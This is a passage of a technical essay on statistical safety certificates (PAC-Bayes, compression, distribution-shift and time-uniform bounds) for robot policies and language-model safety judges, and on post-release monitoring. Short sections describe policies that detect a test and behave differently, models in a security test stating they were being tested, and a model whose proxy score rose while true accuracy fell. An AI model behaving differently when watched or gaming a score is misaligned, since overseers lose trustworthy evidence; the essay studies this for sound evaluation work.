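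A 0-or-1 score is not smooth, but a developer could certify a smooth score that is never below it. For a drone, this score could fall gradually from 1 at a collision to 0 at half a metre from the nearest obstacle. The certificate would then count near misses as partial failures.

Even this score may not vary smoothly with the weights. A small change in an early steering command can send a robot around the other side of an obstacle. In the corridor, the score has to fall from 1 to 0 as w changes by about 0.001, so its slope is around 1,000. With a noise scale of 1, a penalty based on that slope would be far too large for a useful bound.

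Older derandomised bounds rely on margins. A classifier's margin is the score it gives the right answer minus its highest score for a wrong one. Suppose the noise changes every score by less than γ/4, so that margins change by less than γ/2. If the centre makes a mistake, its margin is at most zero, so the noisy classifier's margin is below γ/2. The centre's error rate is therefore no higher than the rate at which the noisy classifier's margin is below γ/2, which the developer can bound.

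This suits a judge that makes one decision per episode, but it requires either large margins or very little noise, and reducing the noise increases the KL divergence. For a robot, small differences in output can accumulate over hundreds of steps, so a large margin at each step of one run doesn't show that the noisy robot would have completed the same run.

### Majority votes

For any fixed policy h, there is an exact relation between its failure rate and that of the noisy policy. Leblanc and Germain (2025), in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, divide episodes into those where h fails and those where it succeeds. If the noisy policy fails at rate a in the first group and rate b in the second, then

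R(Q) = a R(h) + b [1 − R(h)],

so R(h) = [R(Q) − b] / (a − b) when a and b differ. Since b is at least zero, R(h) is at most R(Q)/a. A certificate for h therefore needs a lower limit on a, which measures how often the noisy policy fails when h does.

For the corridor robot, a is only 0.0008, and R(Q)/a is 100%. For a majority vote, a is at least ½, because the vote can be wrong only if at least half of the voters, by weight, are wrong. The vote's error rate is therefore at most twice the average voter's, which is known as the factor-two bound.

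The factor-two bound also covers a linear classifier with two possible answers when it uses the centre weights without noise. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so when the centre weights give the wrong answer, at least half of the noisy draws do too. This argument does not hold for neural networks in general, because their outputs need not respond symmetrically to noise in the weights.

The developer could estimate a from data, but a good policy fails rarely, so there is little data to use. Suppose the KL divergence is 69 and the fixed policy fails in 20 of 1,000 episodes. Even if the noisy policy fails 90% of the time in those 20, Leblanc and Germain's conditional PAC-Bayes bound guarantees only that a is above about 1%. Dividing the noisy policy's 22% limit by 1% gives a limit above 100%, which is vacuous. The conditional bound also requires the developer to choose the fixed policy before seeing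 the sample.

For majority votes, dividing the voters' weights into two groups as evenly as possible can give a factor smaller than two. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the most even split is 0.6 against 0.4. The majority vote is then wrong only when voters holding at least 0.6 of the weight are wrong, so the factor falls from 2 to 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

On 12 classification tasks, this method always gave a certificate at least as tight as those from older bounds, and often about half as large. But tighter certificates sometimes came with worse classifiers. On MNIST, this method had a certified limit of 23.6% and a test error of 22.6%, while the factor-two method had a limit of 26.9% and a test error of 8.0%. A developer who chose the classifier with the lower certificate would nearly triple the number of mistakes. An 8.0% error rate on 10,000 held-out images would give an exact limit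 of about 8.5%.

Bastian and colleagues avoid the factor of two by drawing one set of voting weights and applying a single-draw bound to the resulting vote. They report that training is shorter and that the certificates are competitive with those for randomised votes. When the voters themselves are learned from data, the method splits the data in half and produces two votes, and the bound covers a weighted average of their error rates. If the two votes have equal weight and the bound is 10%, one of them could have an error rate of 20%.

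Voting is hard to apply to robots because policies vote on individual actions, while the certificate is about whole episodes. In the corridor, half of the policies would vote to go left and half right.

### Measuring disagreement with the noisy policy

Another approach is to bound how often the fixed and noisy policies disagree, as *Bound to Disagree* (2026) does. Whenever the fixed policy is wrong, either the noisy policy is also wrong or the two disagree. The fixed policy's error rate is therefore at most the noisy policy's error rate plus the rate of disagreement.

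Measuring how often the noisy and fixed judges disagree requires no labels, which helps when examples are plentiful but expert labels are expensive. If the noisy judge's failure rate has a certified limit of 15% and the developer can show that the two judges disagree on at most 2% of cases, the limit for the fixed judge is 17%. The developer must divide δ between the two bounds.

This doesn't save the developer any work when the policy controls a robot. To find out whether two policies have the same outcome in an environment, the developer has to run both, and running the fixed policy already shows whether it fails.

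### Replacing noise with a short code

Compression avoids the problem by removing the noise. The developer rounds the policy's weights and stores them in a short file. There are finitely many files of a given length, so the prior can give each one a positive probability. A posterior that puts all its probability on one file then has a finite KL divergence from the prior of ln(1/P), where P is the file's prior probability. If the prior halves the probability for each extra bit of file length, each extra bit adds about 0.69 to the divergence.

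The resulting certificate covers the deployed policy itself, provided the developer deploys the rounded version. It is closely related to Langford's Occam's razor bound for choosing among several candidates. That older bound is slightly tighter because it can use the exact binomial calculation and has no ln(2√n) term.

For example, a steering rule with ten weights, each rounded to one of 256 values, takes 80 bits to store. If the rule never fails in 1,000 training episodes, the Occam's razor bound gives an upper limit of 5.7% on its failure rate at 95% confidence, without the developer having to run thousands of noisy copies.

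Lamb and colleagues apply this idea to language-model judges. They adapt existing safety models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to a new set of labelled examples. The original weights are frozen, so, as with noisy adapters, only the adapter's code length counts towards the complexity term.

Their most compact adapters are versions of TinyLoRA. For each weight matrix W0, they compute

W = W0 + UΣ(v_1 P_1 + … + v_u P_u)Vᵀ.

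The matrices U, Σ and V come from W0, the P matrices are random but fixed, and all the adapted matrices in a layer share the trainable numbers v_1 to v_u.

Llama-Guard-3-8B has 32 layers. Storing one number per layer, rounded to −1, 0 or 1, takes 64 bits at two bits each. Each layer also needs a 16-bit scale to convert the rounded number back to its original size, which adds 512 bits and brings the total to 576. The LoRA-GT method uses one scale for the whole network, which reduces the total to 80 bits.

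The code must also specify where the file ends, and adding the file's length in a standard format to do this increases the totals to 592 and 91 bits. Multiplying by ln 2 gives upper bounds on the KL divergence of about 410 and 63. The certificates in the study include a few more bits for the random seed and the choice of adapter settings.

This reduction matters much more for small data sets. The table shows the certified limit at 95% confidence for a judge with an observed error rate of 15%, using the sizes of the study's smallest and largest data sets.

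| Code length | 792 examples | 300,567 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 592 bits | 64.6% | 17.0% |
| 91 bits | 33.5% | 15.8% |

With 792 examples, the longer code gives a vacuous limit for a judge that chooses between two verdicts, but with 300,567 examples it adds only about one percentage point to the limit.

The smaller data set, Egida, contains attempts to trick models into giving unsafe answers. The Llama-Guard-3-8B adapter with one two-bit number per layer had a test error of 14.3% on it and a non-vacuous certified limit of 38.2%.

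The larger data set is BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. The table compares ordinary LoRA adapters with LoRA-GT. All test errors are for the rounded versions.

| Base model | LoRA test error | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA-GT certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 14.6% | 16.8% | 17.4% |
| Llama-Guard-3 1B | 14.6% | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.1% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
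| Llama-Guard-3 8B | 14.0% | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 14.1% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

The LoRA-GT limits are within two percentage points of the test errors, which makes them some of the tightest certificates for large neural networks. The LoRA adapters are more accurate, but their limits are all 100%. Their codes take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits, far more than the number of examples.

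Lamb and colleagues find that most of the loss in accuracy comes from training so few numbers rather than from rounding them. Still, across their LoRA-GT adapters, rounding to two bits raised the average observed error by 6.5 percentage points, while rounding to four bits raised it by only 0.4. Two bits gave better average certificates on the two smaller data sets, where a short code matters most, and four bits did better on the two larger ones.

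The certificates are valid only if the original safety models' training data did not include the certification examples. The researchers say they know of no such overlap, but this is hard to check from outside the companies that trained the models. A developer must also count the bits needed to describe any prompt they chose after looking at the examples. The guarantee assumes that the supervised model stays the same.

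### Compressed judges and held-out tests

Lamb and colleagues argue that their certificates are useful when labelled safety data are scarce. They compared the certificates with Chernoff bounds computed from held-out examples, setting aside between 0.1% and 50% of the training data.

The PAC-Bayes certificates were tighter than the held-out limits when very little data was held out, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out limits became tighter than the certificates once about 10% of the data was held out on Egida and OpenAI's moderation data set, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within three points of each other.

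These held-out sets are small, with about 79 examples for Egida (10% of the dataset) and about 290 for Aegis (1%). The exact binomial limit would require slightly fewer examples.

A held-out test also lets the developer deploy a more accurate judge. Suppose a developer sets aside 1% of BeaverTails, or about 3,000 examples, and an ordinary LoRA adapter has a 14.1% error rate on them. The exact upper limit on its true error rate is then 15.2%, which is lower than every certified limit for LoRA-GT and even the compressed judges' test errors.

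Certificates can also be a poor way to choose between adapters. Of nine LoRA-GT configurations for Llama-Guard-3 1B on Egida, the one with the lowest certificate had an error limit of 39.4% and a test error of 20.4%. Choosing the configuration with the fewest errors on a held-out 10% of the data gave a judge with a test error of 16.8%, although its PAC-Bayes limit was 56.8%. If that judge made 13 errors on the 79 held-out examples, the exact limit would be about 30%, even after a union bound over all nine configurations.

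## Whether the audited conditions match deployment

Every bound so far assumes that the audit episodes are independent draws from one distribution D. A certificate describes deployment only if the deployment episodes also come from D. These assumptions can fail if conditions change after the audit, the audit episodes depend on one another, somebody chooses inputs after certification to make the policy fail, or the policy behaves differently when it detects a test.

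The theorem does not apply if the audit episodes are dependent. In the other cases, the certified limit can be correct for the audit distribution but wrong for the deployed system.

### A bound that allows for changed conditions

Suppose deployment draws its environments from a different distribution D′, and let R′ be the failure rate there. The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds R, the failure rate under D, but not R′. Majumdar and colleagues bound R′ by also assuming that KL(D′‖D) is at most a known number B.

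They derive the robust bound from the change-of-measure inequality in the PAC-Bayes proof, applied here to environments instead of policies. For any function h,

E_D′[h] ≤ KL(D′‖D) + ln E_D[e^h].

Let h be λ for an episode that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, where λ is any positive number. The noisy policy draws its weights from the same posterior in both settings, so the weights add nothing to the KL divergence. The inequality becomes

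λR′ ≤ B + ln(1 − R + R e^λ).

With λ = 1, this is the version that Majumdar and colleagues minimise in training. For R = 3% and B = 0.08, it limits R′ to 13.0%. But the inequality holds for every λ, and the largest value of λR′ − ln(1 − R + R e^λ) is exactly the binary kl, so

kl(R′, R) ≤ B.

The final certificate is the largest R′ that satisfies both this condition and the ordinary PAC-Bayes limit on R. In the example, kl(0.12, 0.03) is 0.12 × ln 4 + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.97), or about 0.081. This is just above 0.08, so a certified 3% becomes just under 12%.

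| Certified under D | B = 0.01 | B = 0.08 | B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7.1% | 22.2% |
| 3% | 5.7% | 12.0% | 31.4% |
| 10% | 14.5% | 23.8% | 49.5% |

A B of 0.08 raises a 0.1% limit on the failure rate to 3.2%. This is a small change in conditions by most standards, equal to the KL divergence between two bell curves of the same width whose centres are 0.4 standard deviations apart. The limit increases by the largest factor in certificates for rare failures.

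A larger audit can't remove this increase. More episodes bring the limit on R closer to R, but B measures a difference between two distributions and does not depend on the sample. If the true failure rate under D is 3%, the robust limit stays near 12% even after a million episodes.

A better proof can't remove the increase in failure rate that a mismatch between the audited distribution D and the deployment distribution D′ can cause. Suppose a fixed policy fails in exactly 3% of the environments in D, and D′ differs from D only in making the failing environments four times as common and the others slightly rarer. The policy then fails 12% of the time under D′, although the KL divergence KL(D′‖D) is about 0.08.

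### An experiment with larger obstacles

Majumdar and colleagues tested the robust bound on their simulated ground robot, again choosing from a finite list of steering rules. All the obstacles in an environment had the same radius, between 0.1 and 1.1 metres. The training distribution favoured small radii, while the test distribution made every radius equally likely. The average radius was 0.11 metres larger under the test distribution, a difference of about 41% of the robot's radius. Because they had specified both distributions, they could calculate the KL divergence between them, which was 0.0819.

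The table compares the robust certificate with an ordinary one for a policy trained directly on environments from the test distribution. All figures are collision rates with the larger obstacles.

| Training environments | Robust limit | Measured | Limit when trained on the test distribution | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 27.6% | 8.1% | 17.0% | 8.0% |
| 1,000 | 23.8% | 8.0% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
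| 5,000 | 19.7% | 8.2% | 11.0% | 7.9% |
| 10,000 | 18.5% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The robust limits were valid but two to three times the measured rates. Five hundred environments from the test distribution gave a lower limit than 10,000 from the training distribution. The ordinary policy's collision rate under the training distribution was about 5.5%, and at that rate even unlimited training data can't bring the robust limit below about 17%.

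Training on the robust bound doesn't seem to have improved the certificate much. With 1,000 environments, the ordinary policy had a limit of 8.9% under the training distribution. Converting that limit with the same B gives 22.4%, slightly lower than the 23.8% from robust training. The published results don't include how often the ordinary policy hit the larger obstacles, so we can't tell from them whether robust training made the robot any safer.

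### Who could know B

Almost nobody could calculate B outside a simulator, because it requires the probability of every environment under both distributions. Majumdar and colleagues themselves describe specifying a distribution over real environments as extremely challenging.

Samples from both settings can establish a lower bound on B but not an upper bound. The change-of-measure inequality implies that, for any h, KL(D′‖D) is at least E_D′[h] − ln E_D[e^h], which a developer can estimate from the samples. An upper bound would require ruling out every difference between the settings, including rare ones. If one deployment environment in a thousand has a glass door and the audit distribution has none, the KL divergence is infinite.

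Other measures of distance are less fragile. Majumdar and colleagues extend their argument to all f-divergences, including total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The failure rate can rise by at most the total variation, so if the glass doors are the only change, they add at most 0.1 percentage points. But the developer still has to know the total variation.

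B is easiest to find when only the mix of known conditions changes, but the developer doesn't need it then, because they can reweight the failure rate for each condition. Suppose a drone fails in 2% of daytime flights and 12% of night flights, and 10% of the audited flights were at night, which gives 3% overall. If 24% of the deployed flights are at night and nothing else changes, reweighting gives a failure rate of 4.4%. B is about 0.08, which gives a robust bound of about 12%. The robust bound is much higher because it allows for any change of that size, including one that specifically makes failing flights more common.

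A developer who can collect enough deployment episodes to study B could also score them. If 300 episodes all succeeded, the exact 95% upper limit on the failure rate in deployment would be 1.0%, without any assumption about D.

### Dependence between audit episodes

Suppose a delivery robot fails every delivery on icy days and none on other days, and 5% of days are icy. An auditor watches 100 deliveries on one day. With probability 95%, all of them succeed, and the auditor reports an upper limit of 3.0% on the failure rate, although the true rate is 5%. The procedure should be wrong at most 5% of the time but is wrong 95% of the time.

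In this example, the PAC-Bayes proof fails at its first calculation, which averages e^(n kl(k/n, R)) using binomial probabilities. With 100 independent episodes the average is at most about 13, but here it is about 10^129, because 100 failures are far more likely than the binomial formula implies. The held-out limit also fails because it uses the same binomial probabilities.

The auditor can fix this by treating each day as one observation and using the share of failed deliveries as its score, since the theorem allows partial scores. A hundred days then count as a hundred observations, however many deliveries the robot makes on each. The days must still be independent, and a week of frost would violate that.

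### Whether language-model agents can have certificates

A language-model agent plans, calls tools and reads the results, so each step depends on earlier ones. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) emphasise that an agent's plans affect the world and what the agent later observes. They list as an open problem how to estimate probability bounds from traces of an agent's steps, which are not independent draws. They also argue that testing alone can't provide systematic assurance, because nobody can list all the possible failures in advance.

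Dependence between steps is a problem only for a bound that treats each step as a data point. An auditor can instead treat each complete run as a data point, as Majumdar and colleagues do with robots, by drawing tasks independently, resetting the agent before each task and scoring the whole run.

Counting steps instead of runs wouldn't help much even if the steps were independent. Suppose an agent completes 500 runs of 50 steps each without a failure. Counting runs gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 0.6% per run. Counting 25,000 independent steps gives a limit of 0.012% per step, which is also about 0.6% per run.

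With whole-run sampling, the auditor also doesn't need a list of possible failures, as long as they can recognise a failure when it happens. That may be hard when an agent quietly leaks data or introduces a subtle bug.

The reset between tasks matters more, because if an agent keeps its memory, one mistaken note can affect hundreds of later runs. Agents that edit the same database also affect each other's results. In these cases the independent unit is larger than a task, perhaps one customer's whole deployment, and the auditor may have only a handful of such units.

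Bensalem and colleagues propose a separate guarantee for each of three stages. One stage checks the plan against the user's intent and the applicable rules, one checks whether the agent is approved to act in the current conditions, and one monitors the agent as it acts. If each stage works with probability 99%, all three work with probability at least 97%, even if their failures are related. An audit of whole runs could instead measure the combined failure rate without estimating each stage's rate.

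The check on operating conditions can stop an agent in a situation outside the approved range, but it doesn't ensure that situations within the range are as common as they were in the audit. A robot approved for both empty and crowded corridors would pass the check every day even as its corridors became more crowded.

### Inputs chosen after certification

The certified failure rate is an average over environments drawn without regard to the policy's weaknesses. An adversary who studies the policy can pick inputs on which it fails. The deployment distribution then depends on the policy, and the theorem does not bound the failure rate under that distribution.

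If a language-model judge wrongly approves 1% of unsafe responses, an attacker who tries 300 random ones has a 95% chance of getting at least one approved. If the judge always gives the same answer, the attacker can reuse that response indefinitely. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the attacker needs about 30,000 attempts for the same chance, which is not many for an automated attack.

The robust bound offers little protection here. If the attacker uses only failing inputs and keeps their relative frequencies, the KL divergence from D is ln(1/R), which is 4.6 when the failure rate R is 1%. The robust limit is then 100% once B reaches 4.6. An attack that uses a kind of text absent from D has infinite divergence from D.

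A developer can include attacks in the audit by sampling them from a fixed collection or a fixed attack program. Lamb and colleagues' certificates for judges, which use known jailbreak attempts, bound the error rate on further attempts from the same source, but an attacker can invent attempts that don't come from that source. Randomised smoothing and formal verification cover inputs chosen by an adversary, within the limits described earlier.

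### Policies that detect a test

An audit measures how often a policy fails under test. If the policy can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in the two, and the measured failure rate may be a poor guide to the rate in deployment. This can happen even if the auditor draws tasks from the right distribution and computes the bound correctly.

A policy could behave differently in testing and deployment without any intent to deceive, for example by responding to a simulator's cleaner images or to the placeholder names in a test file. Such a cue is part of the environment. If every test contains it and no real episode does, the KL divergence between the test and deployment distributions is infinite, even if the tasks are otherwise identical.

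In an October 2026 report on a security test, the UK AI Security Institute found that newer language models attacked less often when it replayed the scenario, but stated more often that they were being tested. Results like these make it hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### Bounds that are valid at every moment

The most direct response to these problems is to keep auditing after release, using randomly selected episodes from real use. These episodes reflect current conditions, and they contain no sign of a test if the checks happen afterwards or are invisible to the policy. But a developer who monitors a system looks at the results repeatedly, and an ordinary limit on the failure rate isn't valid under repeated looks.

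A time-uniform bound solves this problem. With probability at least 1 − δ, it holds simultaneously for every number of episodes, so the developer can check the results at any time and stop for any reason. *A unified recipe for deriving (time-uniform) PAC-Bayes bounds* (Chugg, Wang and Ramdas, 2023) shows how to obtain such bounds by replacing Markov's inequality in the proof with Ville's inequality, a stronger result from 1939.

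Ville's inequality applies to a non-negative score that starts at 1 and is never expected to grow, whatever has happened so far. Such a score has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. If we stop the score the first time it reaches 1/δ, its average is still at most 1, so the probability of reaching 1/δ can't be greater than δ.

Catoni's form shows how this works for PAC-Bayes. For each policy w, start with a score of 1 and after every episode multiply it by

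e^(−βx) / [1 − R(w)(1 − e^(−β))],

where x is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The denominator is the average of the numerator, so the factor averages 1. The average score over policies drawn from the prior is therefore not expected to grow either, and Ville's inequality applies to it. The change of measure then extends the result to every posterior. The outcome is Catoni's original formula, which means that for a fixed β the formula was already valid at every sample size, at no extra cost.

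The kl form doesn't split into one factor per episode, so Chugg and colleagues use a version of Ville's inequality that runs backwards in time. They divide the episodes into periods that double in length and apply a union bound over the periods. The resulting bound at n episodes replaces n with the largest power of two no greater than n and adds a term that grows slowly, from about 4.6 at 100 episodes to 5.8 at 10,000.

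A simpler method works for any PAC-Bayes bound. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) applies a union bound over all sample sizes, giving size n an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²). At 1,000 episodes, this adds about 14.3 to the numerator of the allowance.

The table compares these methods in the earlier example, where the noisy policy fails in 2% of episodes, the KL divergence is 10 and the confidence is 95%.

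| Form of the bound | Valid at every sample size | Limit at 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Maurer's kl form | No | 5.8% |
| kl form with a union bound over sample sizes | Yes | 7.7% |
| kl form with doubling periods | Yes | 9.1% |
| Catoni's form, β = 1 | Yes | 5.1% |

The 9.1% limit is high because 1,000 is just below a power of two, so the bound uses only 512 in the denominator. At 1,024 episodes the limit falls to 6.4%. Chugg and colleagues note that shorter periods reduce this lag but increase the extra term. They also give a version for developers interested in one particular sample size. It matches the ordinary limit at that size and remains valid at larger ones, but its allowance stays the same from then on.

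A developer who monitors one fixed policy doesn't need a PAC-Bayes bound, because a time-uniform version of an ordinary held-out bound has no KL term. A time-uniform PAC-Bayes bound is useful when the developer keeps updating the policy with the same episodes that certify it, because it allows the posterior to change after every episode. However, the developer must then know how the updated policy would have performed in the earlier episodes, and usually can't determine this from the logs of a robot's deliveries.

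### A test with 2,000 verified episodes

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested time-uniform certificates on frozen policies, using an ordinary confidence sequence rather than a PAC-Bayes bound. The certificate gives a lower limit on a policy's value, which is its average success minus penalties for any checks it makes during an episode. If a policy makes no checks, its value is its success rate, so the certificate also gives an upper limit on its failure rate.

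The main experiment had 560 training runs on synthetic tasks that required a policy to remember early clues while moving through a corridor or a grid. Each run ended with 2,000 fresh episodes whose outcomes Wang verified. Because the tasks were synthetic, Wang could compare the limits with the policies' true values.

The 95% limits held in 551 of the 560 runs, or 98.4%. Some runs produced the same policy in the same task and so shared a sample. Of the 404 distinct certificates, 399 held. In another 220 runs, Wang checked the limit after each of the 2,000 episodes, and it held throughout in 218.

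These results confirm that the method works when its assumptions hold. Every certified policy stayed fixed, and its episodes were independent draws from an unchanging task. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if conditions changed during the audit.

Another of Wang's experiments shows why the outcomes need to be verified. A small language model was trained on arithmetic using a free score that partly rewarded copying a classmate's suggested answer, which was right only 30% of the time. Training raised the score to 0.96 while true accuracy fell to 32%, so a monitor that relied on the score would have reported excellent performance.

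Verification doesn't have to cover every episode. Wang selects episodes for checking at random with probability ρ and estimates each outcome as

g + (V/ρ)(Y − g),

where g is a cheap prediction, Y is the true outcome, and V is 1 if the episode is checked and 0 otherwise. The estimate is correct on average even if g is badly wrong, though a better g reduces its variance. In the arithmetic task, checking 5% of responses and correcting the free score in this way gave a final accuracy of 96.5%. The selection has to be random. Checking only the episodes that users complain about would miss any failure they don't notice.

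### Detecting a change after release

A time-uniform bound can still be valid when conditions vary, but it then limits the average, over the episodes so far, of each episode's chance of failure given everything that came before it. Chugg and colleagues show that bounds based directly on Ville's inequality don't require independent episodes, but their kl bound still needs independent draws from one distribution.

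For the delivery robot on a day without ice, the chance of failure, assessed before each delivery, is 5% for the first and zero for the other 99. The average is 0.05%, so a limit of 3.0% is correct for that day but does not bound tomorrow's failure rate. An average can also hide a recent deterioration. A system that fails in 1% of its first 9,000 episodes and 10% of the next 1,000 has an average failure rate of 1.9%.

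Researchers have therefore developed tests that raise an alarm when performance gets worse. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use testing by betting, a method that makes few assumptions about how conditions change and controls the rate of false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's running average error has risen too far above its level under normal conditions.

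A simple betting test for a 5% failure limit starts with a score of 1, doubles it after each failure and multiplies it by 18/19 after each success. If the chance of failure never exceeds 5%, the score's expected value does not grow, so by Ville's inequality the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the level that triggers an alarm. If the failure rate is 10% from the start, the alarm takes about 145 episodes to go off.

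But the test reacts slowly after a good period. During 500 episodes with a 1% failure rate, the score typically shrinks to less than a billionth. If the rate then jumps to 10%, the alarm takes about 1,270 more episodes to sound. The developer could start a new score every week, dividing the 5% chance of a false alarm among the weeks. Each score then needs a higher threshold, but a new score hasn't shrunk during the earlier weeks.

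These tests limit the chance of a false alarm, and a monitor that never raises an alarm would also meet that limit. The absence of an alarm therefore doesn't certify that the failure rate is acceptable. A certificate must limit the chance of false reassurance, so the developer still needs an upper limit on the failure rate, computed from the verified episodes.

Some monitoring methods also assume that scores are independent, or make the slightly weaker assumption that they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines forecasting systems that adjust themselves during use and monitor their own errors. Successive errors in these systems can be correlated, and overlapping forecasts and the system's own adjustments can strengthen the correlation, so a monitor built for exchangeable scores may lose its guarantee.

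Random checks also tend to miss rare attacks. If one episode in 10,000 is a successful attack, a random sample of 3,000 episodes has about a 26% chance of including at least one.
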